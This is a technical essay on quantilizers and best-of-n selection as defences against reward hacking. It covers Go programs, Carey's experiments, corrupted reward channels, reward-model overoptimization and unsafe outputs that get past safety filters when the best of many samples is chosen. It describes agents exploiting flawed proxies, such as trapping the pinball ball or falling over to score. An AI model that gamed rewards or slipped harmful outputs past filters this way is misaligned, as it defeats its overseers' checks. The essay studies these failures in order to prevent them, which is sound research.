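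AlphaGo's estimate of who is winning can still be wrong. It ranked moves by their estimated chance of victory, and a search for the highest estimate tends to find overestimates, in Go as elsewhere. Partly for this reason, AlphaGo played the most visited move rather than the one with the highest average value, because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers. If these were different moves, the match version searched for longer. These precautions did not always work, and AlphaGo lost the game in which Lee played move 78. But an overrated move can at worst lose a game, and everyone can see the result. The developers could also easily measure the program's strength by having it play, and before the Lee match it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

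Move 37 was a rare but harmless success, which shows that a multiplier of 10,000 need not be dangerous. But a system that always chose an equally rare market manipulation would have the same multiplier, so move 37 is not evidence that rare solutions are safe in general.

### Programs that learned without human games

DeepMind soon dropped the human prior from its Go programs. AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, was given the rules and started from completely random play. A single network outputs move probabilities and a predicted winner. The program plays against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations for each move. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's visit counts and its predictions closer to the actual results. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

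A good move with a tiny prior can become likely if the search finds that it leads to wins. The search then visits the move often, which raises the probability that the network will give to similar moves in future. AlphaGo Zero replaces a quarter of the prior with random noise at the start of each practice search, so that any legal move has some chance of being tried.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the first version played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook the program that had beaten Lee, and at the end of training it beat that program 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human data and beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

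DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on the KGS games, which shows more directly what human data contributed. The human-trained network predicted human experts' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred variations that nobody had known.

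A quantilizer that used AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities as its base distribution could play superhuman moves with a much larger q. The bound would then limit its expected cost relative to AlphaGo Zero's rather than a person's. That makes no difference in Go, but in a task with hidden costs, a designer would first need some reason to trust the self-taught system.

### How human play changed

People also learned from the programs. Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million decisions by professional players from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how much each decision lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's best move. The quality of human decisions stayed fairly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier. Before the programs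 appeared, novel moves lowered the chance of winning by an average of about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.1 points, even though the other moves had also improved by 0.6 points.

Memorization does not fully explain the change. About 40 percent of human decisions matched KataGo's choice, but Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement in the rest. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would help little. The timing strongly suggests that the programs caused the improvement, although it is unclear from the study exactly how.

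The base probability of a single pattern can change greatly. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the first eight moves in each corner of the board in 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most popular pattern of the later period had almost never occurred before February 2017, when the first strong program became publicly available. Its share soon reached 18.7 percent. If we treat the whole pattern as one action, a quantilizer based on the older games would have needed a very small q to choose it reliably, whereas one based on games from the peak would need a q of about 0.19, a multiplier of just over 5. The pattern was as good in 2010 as it is now, so this difference comes only from a change in how people play.

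This convergence made human play less varied. The four most common patterns had made up 8 to 13 percent of the total for about 15 years, and their share then rose to 37 percent. A win-or-lose score does not measure this loss of variety, though the harm is mild and comes more from the programs' popularity than from any particular move.

However, Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analyzed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had only a modest, short-lived effect on the distribution of opening moves. The two findings are compatible because Beheim looks at the first two moves, which leave less room for novelty than an eight-move corner sequence. Beheim also shows that base probabilities shifted long before AI. One reply in a well-known opening had been gaining popularity, with a respectable record of wins, but it soon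 vanished from professional play after the great player Go Seigen criticized it in 1996.

Human players are still weaker than the best Go programs. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start in the deciding game, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Some of the best moves are presumably still rare in human play, although they may not be the same moves that were rare in 2016.

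The success mass of a task therefore depends on whose behavior is measured and when. The 1 in 10,000 for move 37 probably describes strong KGS players before 2016, and more than a third of their games in the training data were handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. Lee Sedol was not typical of that group, so his chance of finding move 78 may have been far higher than the reported figure. Even among professionals, choices vary with skill. By 2021, the ten most common corner patterns made up 66.8 percent of those started by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6 percent for the bottom tenth.

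Waiting until people have learned the rare solution, and then quantilizing over the new base, would make the multiplier smaller but might not make the quantilizer safer. People would by then be partly copying a machine, and Choi and colleagues point out that Go programs do not explain why their moves are good. In a field with hidden costs, people who copied high-scoring actions without understanding them could make the harmful ones common too. The base's probability of harmful actions would then rise along with its probability of successful ones, and the ratio between them might be no better than before.

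## Three simulated tasks with human demonstrations

In a 2019 study, Carey trained quantilizers on recordings of people attempting three simulated tasks. Carey gave each task a deliberately flawed score to see what quantilizers do when the score leaves something out. In Go, by contrast, winning is nearly all that matters, so AlphaGo could safely play moves that people almost never choose. The study's networks are tiny by current standards, but it is still the main direct test of quantilizers.

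### The tasks and their flawed scores

All three tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect reward by trial and error. Carey kept each problem's rules but changed the reward that the program receives.

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it can climb the hill on the right and reach a flag. True performance is −1 for every time step, so reaching the flag sooner scores higher. The proxy reward at each step is how far to the right the car is. Reaching the flag ends the attempt, so a car can collect more proxy reward by staying on the right-hand slope than by finishing.

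Hopper is a one-legged robot with three joints. Its true performance is the number of time steps it lasts plus the distance it travels. The proxy is the average forward lean of its ankle. This proxy is reasonable because leaning forward helps in walking and correlated with better performance in the human attempts. But the robot can also lean far forward by falling over.

Video Pinball is an Atari game with a known exploit. A player can trap the ball between two bumpers and keep it there indefinitely by nudging the table. The proxy is the game score, and true performance is that score minus a penalty for the share of time the ball spends between those bumpers.

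The experimenter played Mountain Car 901 times by hand. Carey and a student volunteer produced 3,835 Hopper attempts in about four hours. The 380 pinball games came from the Atari Grand Challenge, a public dataset of human play.

### Training by imitation

In tasks with many steps, the "action" a quantilizer selects is a whole way of carrying out the task. Carey ranked the human attempts by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to predict what the person did at each moment of those attempts, a method known as behavioral cloning. Carey trained an imitator, equivalent to q = 1, in the same way on all the attempts.

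The other baseline in each task was a reinforcement-learning program that maximized the proxy: SARSA for Mountain Car, PPO for Hopper and Rainbow for Video Pinball. Carey chose a simple form of SARSA because it could master Mountain Car when given the true reward. A deep-learning alternative got stuck even with the true reward, so its failure with the proxy would not have been evidence that the proxy was at fault.

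Besides the usual errors of learning from a sample, the Hopper networks depart from the definition of a quantilizer in how their predictions were turned into actions. The networks predicted whether a person would push each joint forward, push it backward or leave it alone, and the robot applied the average of the prediction. If people pushed forward half the time and backward half the time, the robot would not push at all. Most averages are fractional pushes that the human players' controls could not produce, so their base probability is zero and the cost bound does not cover them.

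### Results

The reinforcement learners exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell, and the pinball program trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true performance than the reinforcement learners in each task.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q did not improve on it much. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore holds for the optimizer baselines but not for the imitation baseline. The paper also describes the tested quantilizers inconsistently. Its methods text gives a range of q from 0.125 to 0.5, while the results figure, which uses five training runs, covers 0.5,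 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The only quantilizer that clearly beat the imitator, with q = 0.01, is therefore outside the range given in the text.

Carey expected the Hopper result, because the attempts with the most forward lean were also better than average. The attempts probably also left a lot of room for improvement. With 3,835 in four hours, they averaged less than four seconds each, so most presumably ended in a quick fall.

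The weaker results may be due to the proxy picking out worse attempts, or to the networks having too few examples left to learn from. Training an imitator on a random 1 percent of the attempts would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study did not do this.

### Running out of demonstrations

The number of examples shrinks in proportion to q:

| Task | Human attempts | Top 10% | Top 1% |
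|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | 90 | 9 |
| Hopper | 3,835 | 384 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | 380 | 38 | 4 |

With N recorded attempts, this method cannot make q smaller than 1/N, at which point the network copies a single attempt. For the largest of the three datasets, that limits the multiplier to 3,835. If people solved a task once in a million attempts, a dataset of that size would have about a 0.4 percent chance of containing even one solution. Collecting 38 solutions, as many examples as the successful Hopper quantilizer had, would take about 38 million attempts, or four and a half years of continuous play at the pace of the Hopper recordings.

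Other researchers have measured how discarding demonstrations affects performance. In offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of recordings, a common baseline is to clone only the best attempts. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) uses this baseline with the top 10% of attempts. These studies rank attempts by true reward, so they separate the effect of having less data from that of a flawed score.

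*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) compares this baseline with programs that learn from every attempt, each labeled with the reward it earned. Such a program can use what it learns from poor attempts when it aims for a high reward, whereas cloning the top fraction discards that information. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), such a program beat cloning the top 10, 25 or 40 percent in most of the games tested. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) found that filtering gave no benefit on real robots. On its hardest task, cloning the best half of the attempts scored 0.72 and cloning all of them scored 0.82, although the scores varied enough that the gap could be chance.

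A designer could avoid discarding recordings by training an imitator on all of them, drawing many new attempts from it and keeping the best. But if q is tiny, the attempts kept could all be the result of the imitator's errors, as with the learned model of the chemist.

### Quantilizing without human data

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a quantilizer that needs no demonstrations. The agent moves among a finite number of states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In most states this is the true reward, but in a few "corrupt" states a bug or faulty sensor can give a worthless state a high observed reward. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

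The agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. The base distribution is uniform over states, and the harm mass h is the fraction of states that are corrupt. If a fraction q of the states meet the reward threshold, the agent's chance of picking a corrupt one is at most h/q, the same ratio as in the cost bound. Any uncorrupted state it picks has a true reward of at least δ.

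Everitt and colleagues also assume that good states are plentiful, with at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states passing the threshold. The expected true reward is then at least

δ × (1 − h/(1 − δ)).

A higher threshold raises the first factor but leaves fewer uncorrupted states, so corrupt states can make up a larger share of those that remain. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √h, which guarantees a reward of (1 − √h)². If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the guarantee is about 0.94. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can end up with almost no true reward.

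The result depends on good states being common. If only one state in a million were good and 0.1 percent were corrupt, the corrupt states would outnumber the good ones a thousand to one. If all the corrupt states looked as good as the good ones, the quantilizer would almost certainly pick a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues are more hopeful about the boat race, where driving in circles earned only about 20 percent more points than winning. An agent willing to give up those points could choose among many ways of winning.

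The experiment used a small grid of tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles each had a true reward of 0.9. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learner, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.03 or less. With four goals, quantilizers with different thresholds averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, close to the 0.72 expected from choosing evenly among the five high-reward tiles. With one goal, they averaged only 0.05 to 0.38.

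Individual runs differed widely from these averages, because an agent that settled on the corrupt tile got almost nothing. With one goal, all three thresholds admitted the same two tiles, so in theory each quantilizer should have averaged about 0.45, but the one with the strictest threshold averaged 0.05. The gap presumably comes from how the agents explored and learned. Everitt and colleagues also define a quantilizer for environments where an agent can't stay in a good state, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

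Direct tests since 2019 are hard to find. Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilizers as an alternative to their own method, but their experiments compare different penalties for departing from a base policy. Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, outlined a quantilizer for deep reinforcement learning. The project would train an agent to stay close to a reference policy, and would cap the agent's reward so that it gains nothing by going far above a chosen threshold. Kolb warned that some attempts pass the threshold by luck, and that an agent that copies them may take risks that usually fail. No published results seem to have followed.

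### When hidden effects can also be good

The cost bound assumes that whatever the score omits is harmful. Carey worked out what happens without this assumption. Let I(a) be the *hidden reward* of an action, which is positive for an unscored benefit and negative for an unscored harm. The designer knows only that its average under the base distribution is at least −k. The policy with the best guarantee then depends on how large the hidden benefits and harms can be.

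Suppose first that hidden benefits cannot exceed some limit c, while harms can be any size. The amount by which an action falls short of the limit, c − I(a), is never negative, so the cost bound applies to it. Its base average is at most k + c, and quantilizing multiplies that by at most 1/q. The guaranteed value is therefore

expected U under Q + c − (k + c)/q.

With c = 0, this is the guarantee from the original theory. When c is positive, some quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but the best q may be 1, which amounts to imitation.

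Now suppose that harms cannot exceed c but benefits have no limit. Always taking the highest-scoring action guarantees that action's score minus c, and imitation guarantees the base's average score minus k. The better of these two is always the best available guarantee. A quantilizer's guarantee is worse because an opponent could attach a large benefit to an action the quantilizer discards and the maximum harm to every action it keeps. The benefit makes the human average look acceptable, but the quantilizer gets only the harm.

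If benefits and harms are both unbounded, only exact imitation of people has any guarantee. Every other policy takes some action more often than people do and another less often. An adversary can assign an enormous harm to the first action and a benefit to the second that offsets this harm in the human average. Even a quantilizer with q = 0.99 can then lose an arbitrarily large amount.

The table applies these results, with k = 0.1, to the three trades from the first section, where C is the high-scoring manipulation.

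| Limits on hidden reward | Imitation | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Always choosing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefits, unlimited harms | 1.35 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Benefits up to 1, unlimited harms | 1.35 | −4.5 | −99 |
| Unlimited benefits, harms up to 5 | 1.35 | 0.5 | 5 |
| No limits | 1.35 | none | none |

A possible hidden benefit of 1, no more than the score of a routine trade, lowers the quantilizer's guarantee from 4.5 to −4.5.

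Video Pinball is the only one of Carey's tasks that fits the original assumption, because its hidden reward is a penalty. In the other two, true performance can be far above or far below the proxy. Quantilizing still worked best in Hopper, even though it had no guarantee there. The theorems describe the worst case, and the Hopper task was not adversarial.

### Butterfly effects

The case without limits makes Taylor's early worry about butterfly effects more precise. Suppose that half of a trader's ordinary trades lead to a distant harm of 1,000 and the other half to a distant benefit of 1,000. The trader's average hidden reward is zero, but in the original theorem, k includes only the harms, so k is 500 and the guarantee at q = 0.1 is about −5,000. Including the benefits makes k zero, but then the quantilizer has no guarantee.

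Even without a guarantee, a quantilizer need not do worse than the trader. If a trade's profit is unrelated to its distant effects, selecting trades by profit keeps good and bad effects in equal proportion, and the average hidden reward stays at zero. The danger arises if profit is correlated with harm, for instance because the most profitable trades are also the most disruptive. A system that can predict distant effects would make the problem worse if its score rewarded the harmful ones. When a task requires a one-in-a-million action, the quantilizer discards almost all the behavior that produced the balance between good and bad effects, and the designer has very little evidence about what remains.

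Limiting how widely the true reward varies restores a guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) extends Laidlaw and colleagues' approach by training a policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. It also fixes the variance of the true reward under the base policy. Large harms and benefits cancel in an average, but both increase the variance, so the worst-case reward can no longer make them arbitrarily large. In five environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

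The penalty in Liu and colleagues' guarantee depends on the chi-squared divergence, which for a quantilizer is 1/q − 1 when the cutoff falls exactly between two actions. The true reward can therefore fall below the base's average by at most about 1/√q standard deviations. For a one-in-a-million task, this limit is about 1,000 standard deviations.

The same reasoning gives a limit on the chemist's risk of catastrophe. If one attempt in a billion is catastrophic, the standard deviation is about 0.00003, and multiplying it by 1,000 gives a limit of about 3 percent, compared with 0.1 percent from the ordinary cost bound. In general, the variance argument replaces h/p with roughly its square root, which is larger whenever h/p is less than 1. A designer who uses the variance argument can allow for hidden benefits, but gets a weaker limit on rare catastrophes and still needs them to be much rarer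 than solutions.

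## Sampling a language model many times and keeping the best answer

Carey's quantilizers soon ran out of demonstrations. A language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, removes that shortage because a designer can draw as many outputs from it as they can pay for. The usual method is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n outputs for the same prompt, rates each with a scoring function, and keeps the one with the highest score. The base distribution is the model's distribution over outputs, and "harm under the base" means the harm done by a single ordinary output.

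### A close relative of the quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling obeys a cost bound of its own. Hidden costs are never negative, so the cost of the winning output is at most the total cost of all n outputs. That total is on average n times the cost of one draw, so

expected cost under best-of-n ≤ n × expected cost under D.

Best-of-n can return an output only if at least one of the n draws produces it, so it also makes no output more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. The number of samples n plays the same role as 1/q in a quantilizer. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this bound in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* to limit the damage that scoring errors can do.

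A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes every output in the top tenth ten times as likely, while best-of-10 does this only for the very best outputs. In 35 percent of cases, none of the ten draws lands in the top tenth. On average, the quantilizer's output is at the 95th percentile of the model's outputs and the best-of-10 output is at the 91st. Matching the quantilizer's average takes 19 draws, which can make some outputs almost 19 times as likely. This is expected from Taylor's proof that no policy beats a quantilizer under the same limit on how much any output's probability can be multiplied.

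Sampling becomes quantilizing if the system draws N outputs and returns a random one from the best N/M, instead of always returning the best. Each output in that group has an M/N chance of being returned, so no output becomes more than N × M/N = M times as likely, however large N is. With 1,000 draws and a random pick from the best 100, the multiplier is at most 10. Sriraman and Block derive the same rule by looking for the policy with the highest expected score after a penalty for making outputs more than M times as likely. The solution is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The sampling version gives any event a probability within 1/N of the exact quantilizer's.

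### How many samples a rare solution takes

To have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, we need about 3/p samples, where p is the probability that a single sample succeeds. A task that the model solves once in 10,000 outputs takes about 30,000 samples, and a one-in-a-million task takes about three million. The upper bound on expected harm grows in proportion to the number of samples, so with 30,000 samples it is 30,000 times the expected harm of a single output.

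The multiplier is lower if the scorer only passes or fails outputs and the system breaks ties at random. The winner is then a random draw from the solutions whenever the samples contain one, so the multiplier is 0.95/p, or 9,500, the smallest possible for a 95 percent success rate. A graded score that always prefers one particular solution can raise that solution's multiplier to nearly 30,000.

The designer can also try to raise p, for instance by prompting for the work of a more capable author or by training the model on selected outputs. But whatever p is, these sample counts assume that the scorer ranks every success above every failure.

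### Measured success masses

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 outputs per problem and counted a problem as solved if any output was correct. The models are weak by current standards, which makes rare successes easy to find. The tasks below are programming contests (CodeContests), math word problems (MATH) and repairs to real software projects (SWE-bench Lite). The last column gives the share of problems the model would have solved if every problem had the same success mass.

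| Model and task | Solved with one sample | Samples | Solved by at least one | If all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | nearly 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | nearly 100% |

The one-sample rate is the success mass averaged over problems, and the gap between the last two columns shows how misleading that average is. Gemma's success mass averaged about 0.3 percent on the 7 percent of problems it could solve and was close to zero on the others. A designer who knows only a model's average success rate cannot tell what multiplier the next problem will need.

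*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the equal-difficulty curve is an upper limit, and that the shortfall depends on how many problems the model rarely solves. If there are many, halving the share of unsolved problems multiplies the required number of samples by a fixed factor. If that factor is four, cutting the unsolved share from 40 percent to 5 percent takes 64 times as many samples. Problems with a success mass of exactly zero remain unsolved however many samples are drawn. Brown and colleagues may have found such a case in the Pythia models, which solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training included little code.

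Sampling cannot distinguish a success mass of zero from one too small to show up. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used between 16,384 and 32,768 samples per problem, so success masses much below one in 30,000 still look like zero. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to predict the results of large samples from a fixed budget, and stresses that the uncertainty matters most on hard problems, where success masses can be extremely small. In one of the largest searches, DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode was still improving at a million samples per problem.

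Another approach is to make the samples deliberately different from one another. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) tested this on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. With 640 samples per problem, ordinary sampling solved 110 of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, and the more varied samples solved 129. However, the varied samples are not independent draws from the model's ordinary distribution, so the n-fold cost bound does not cover them.

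### Recognizing a solution among the failures

The figures above count correct answers using a test suite or an answer key. Without one, most of the benefit can disappear. On MATH problems, the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9 percent at 100 samples to 98.44 percent at 10,000. When Brown and colleagues picked one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a learned scorer, the accuracy of their best method rose only from 40.50 percent to 41.41 percent over the same range.

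Voting misses rare solutions because it picks the model's most common answer. *ScaleDiag* (2026) found the same problem in models that locate where to click on a computer screen. At least one of eight samples was correct 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points more often than the model's single default answer. But when the default answer was wrong and a sample was right, often only one or two of the eight samples were correct, and a method that looked for clusters of nearby points failed to select them.

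Automatic checkers make mistakes too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. On CodeContests, the tests rejected known correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems. When solutions are rare, accepting a wrong answer is more dangerous than rejecting a correct one, because the wrong answers that pass can outnumber the real solutions, as the chemist's duds did.

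A model can also reach the right answer by luck. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 answers marked correct on grade-school math problems and found it sound in over 90 percent of cases. Of the 15 answers to problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, 11 had sound reasoning and one did not. The other three came from a problem whose official answer was wrong. It was the only problem in the set for which the larger Llama model never gave the official answer in 10,000 attempts.

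### True quality under a flawed scorer

Tasks such as giving advice have no test suite, so developers use a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when best-of-n uses such a model to choose the output. Paying people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's judgments, used the smaller models to select outputs, and then scored the selected outputs with the gold model.

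True quality first rose with n and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gain over an ordinary output as

d × (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

with α and β depending on the scorer. The quantity d² is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here the average logarithm of the factor by which best-of-n has raised the probability of the output it returns. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held up in a test at n = 60,000. By this formula the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. If quality peaks at n = 19, for example, it is back to that of an ordinary output at about n = 8,000, well short of the 30,000 samples that a one-in-10,000 task requires.

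Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They trained the scorer on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true quality reached at any number of samples grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the useful number of samples grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. Three million samples would then require at least several hundred thousand relevant comparisons.

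*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The paper presents a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as the number of samples n grows or reverses exactly once, which would let a designer tune n by looking for a single peak. The theorem seems too broad as stated. If good outputs sit in two separate bands of score, one near the median and one near the 99.9th percentile, quality can fall at first, recover around n = 1,000 and then fall again. Rare solutions could easily produce this pattern, so the first peak may not be the highest.

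The decline also depends on how the system uses the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall on grade-school math problems with standard best-of-n, but results kept improving as n increased when the scoring was more pessimistic.

### How the base model's coverage limits selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connect these results to the success mass. They compare best-of-n with an ideal policy and measure the base model's *coverage* by how much more likely the ideal policy's outputs are under that policy than under the base model. If the ideal policy draws at random from the base model's solutions, each solution becomes 1/p times as likely, so the coverage number is 1/p and coverage is worse when solutions are rarer.

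Let ε² be the scorer's average squared error on the model's ordinary outputs, with rewards between 0 and 1. Up to constant factors, the true reward that best-of-n loses relative to this ideal policy is then at most

e^(−np) + √(nε²).

The first term is roughly the chance that no sample solves the task, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term applies the cost bound to squared scoring error. Best-of-n can multiply that error by at most n, and the square root turns it back into an average error. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, n is 30,000, and the scorer's only fault is to give full marks to one worthless output in a million. Then ε² is 0.000001, the first term is 0.05, and the second is 0.17. If the scorer makes this mistake once in 10,000 outputs, as often as the model succeeds, the second term exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

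A better way of choosing among the samples cannot fully solve this problem. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, however many samples it draws, there are cases where the loss is at least a quarter of √(ε²/p). When errors are as common as solutions, that is 0.25. Their own algorithm comes within a constant factor of this limit. It does so by penalizing the chi-squared divergence, the same measure of departure from the base that Laidlaw and colleagues used. In experiments on grade-school math problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the new algorithm's accuracy did not fall.

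Sriraman and Block reply that best-of-n looks worse than it is because Huang and colleagues measure expected reward. Measured by win rate, which is how often a judge would prefer the chosen output to an ordinary one, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is about as good as any method can be. Win rate is a sensible measure for a chatbot's style but a poor one for rare catastrophes, because a disastrous output counts as one lost comparison, just as a dull one does.

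### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

The harm from a flawed scorer depends mostly on its largest errors. Suppose first that the score is true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Bell curves are light-tailed, meaning that very large values almost never occur. Gao and colleagues show that in this case half of any gain in score is real, so taking more samples always improves true quality, though slowly. For example, the highest-scoring of 10,000 outputs scores about 5.4 above average, and its true quality is about 2.7 above average.

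Suppose instead that the errors are heavy-tailed, and the chance of an error above z is 1/z². The largest of 10,000 errors is then typically around 100, while hardly any output has a true quality above 4. The selected output is therefore almost always the one with the largest error. Since errors here are unrelated to quality, its true quality is on average no better than an ordinary output's. If the overrated outputs also tend to be harmful, the result is worse than not selecting. A check on a few hundred outputs would probably miss this problem, because only one error in 10,000 exceeds 100.

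Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a common setup in which a safety filter removes bad outputs and a reward model ranks the rest. Some unsafe outputs pass the filter. If their scores have a heavier upper tail than those of the safe outputs, the chance of choosing an unsafe output approaches certainty as n grows, however few of the outputs are unsafe.

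In the simulation, 39 percent of outputs are safe and pass the filter, 1 percent are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60 percent. Safe outputs have a true quality of 0.8 and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. For unsafe outputs that pass, the true quality is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1. Among 8,192 samples, the highest-scoring of roughly 3,200 safe outputs scores about 1.5 and the highest-scoring of roughly 80 unsafe ones scores about 2.6, so the selected output is nearly always unsafe.

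Wachi and colleagues also tested real models on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They drew 256 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Llama Guard, and ranked those that passed with one of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork. A separate classifier labeled each chosen response as safe or unsafe. The table compares these results with the simulation and with a constructed worst case, in which one output in a million is harmful and always scores highest.

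| Case | n | Unsafe choices with one sample | Unsafe choices with n samples | Cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed worst case | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.09995% | 0.1% |
| Simulation | 8,192 | 2.3% | 99.96% | vacuous |
| Qwen, ranked by Beaver | 256 | 9.1% | 13.4% | vacuous |
| Qwen, ranked by Skywork | 256 | 9.1% | 6.8% | vacuous |

The worst case almost reaches the bound, so no general theorem could give a bound much lower than an n-fold increase in harm. With two real scorers on one set of prompts, the rate of harm rose by about half or even fell, but these are typical results, and a designer who used a different scorer could not assume a similar one. Experiments on average quality, such as those of Gao and colleagues, don't test the theorem either, because a rare catastrophe hardly changes an average.

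Staying close to the base distribution protects against the bad cases but gives somewhat worse results in the good ones. Wachi and colleagues tried a chi-squared penalty like the one Huang and colleagues use. The penalty sharply reduced unsafe choices in the simulation, but with the Skywork scorer, the penalized method chose unsafe responses 8.7 percent of the time, more often than plain best-of-n.

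### Estimating harms too rare to sample

When the bound is not vacuous, using it requires an estimate of the harm mass h. This is easier in one respect for a language model than for a human chemist, because the model assigns a probability to each successive word. A designer can multiply these to get the exact probability of any particular output, even one too rare to turn up in a billion samples. But h is still hard to estimate, because a harm can take countless forms and its probability depends on the prompt.

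In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the variation between prompts. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 queries asking how to make it, and computed the probability that a Claude model would respond to each query with a specific harmful sentence. They then tried to use a small set of queries to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

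The method converts each probability P into a score, −ln(−ln P). Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggest that among the riskiest queries this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the small set and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time.

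Over all the settings for this test, the figure was 72 percent, and a minority of large misses raised the typical error to a factor of about 50. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. If a designer forecasts a harm mass of one in a billion and the true figure is 50 times higher, the safety bound with a million-fold multiplier allows a 5 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 0.1 percent.

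The same method predicted how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different instructions, though only on artificial multiple-choice questions. The tests extended the line by at most a factor of about a thousand, and at that range, predicting the worst of a billion queries would take about a million test queries. That is far fewer than the three billion harmless trials that the rule of three requires, but the prediction assumes that the line stays straight and that later queries resemble the tested ones.

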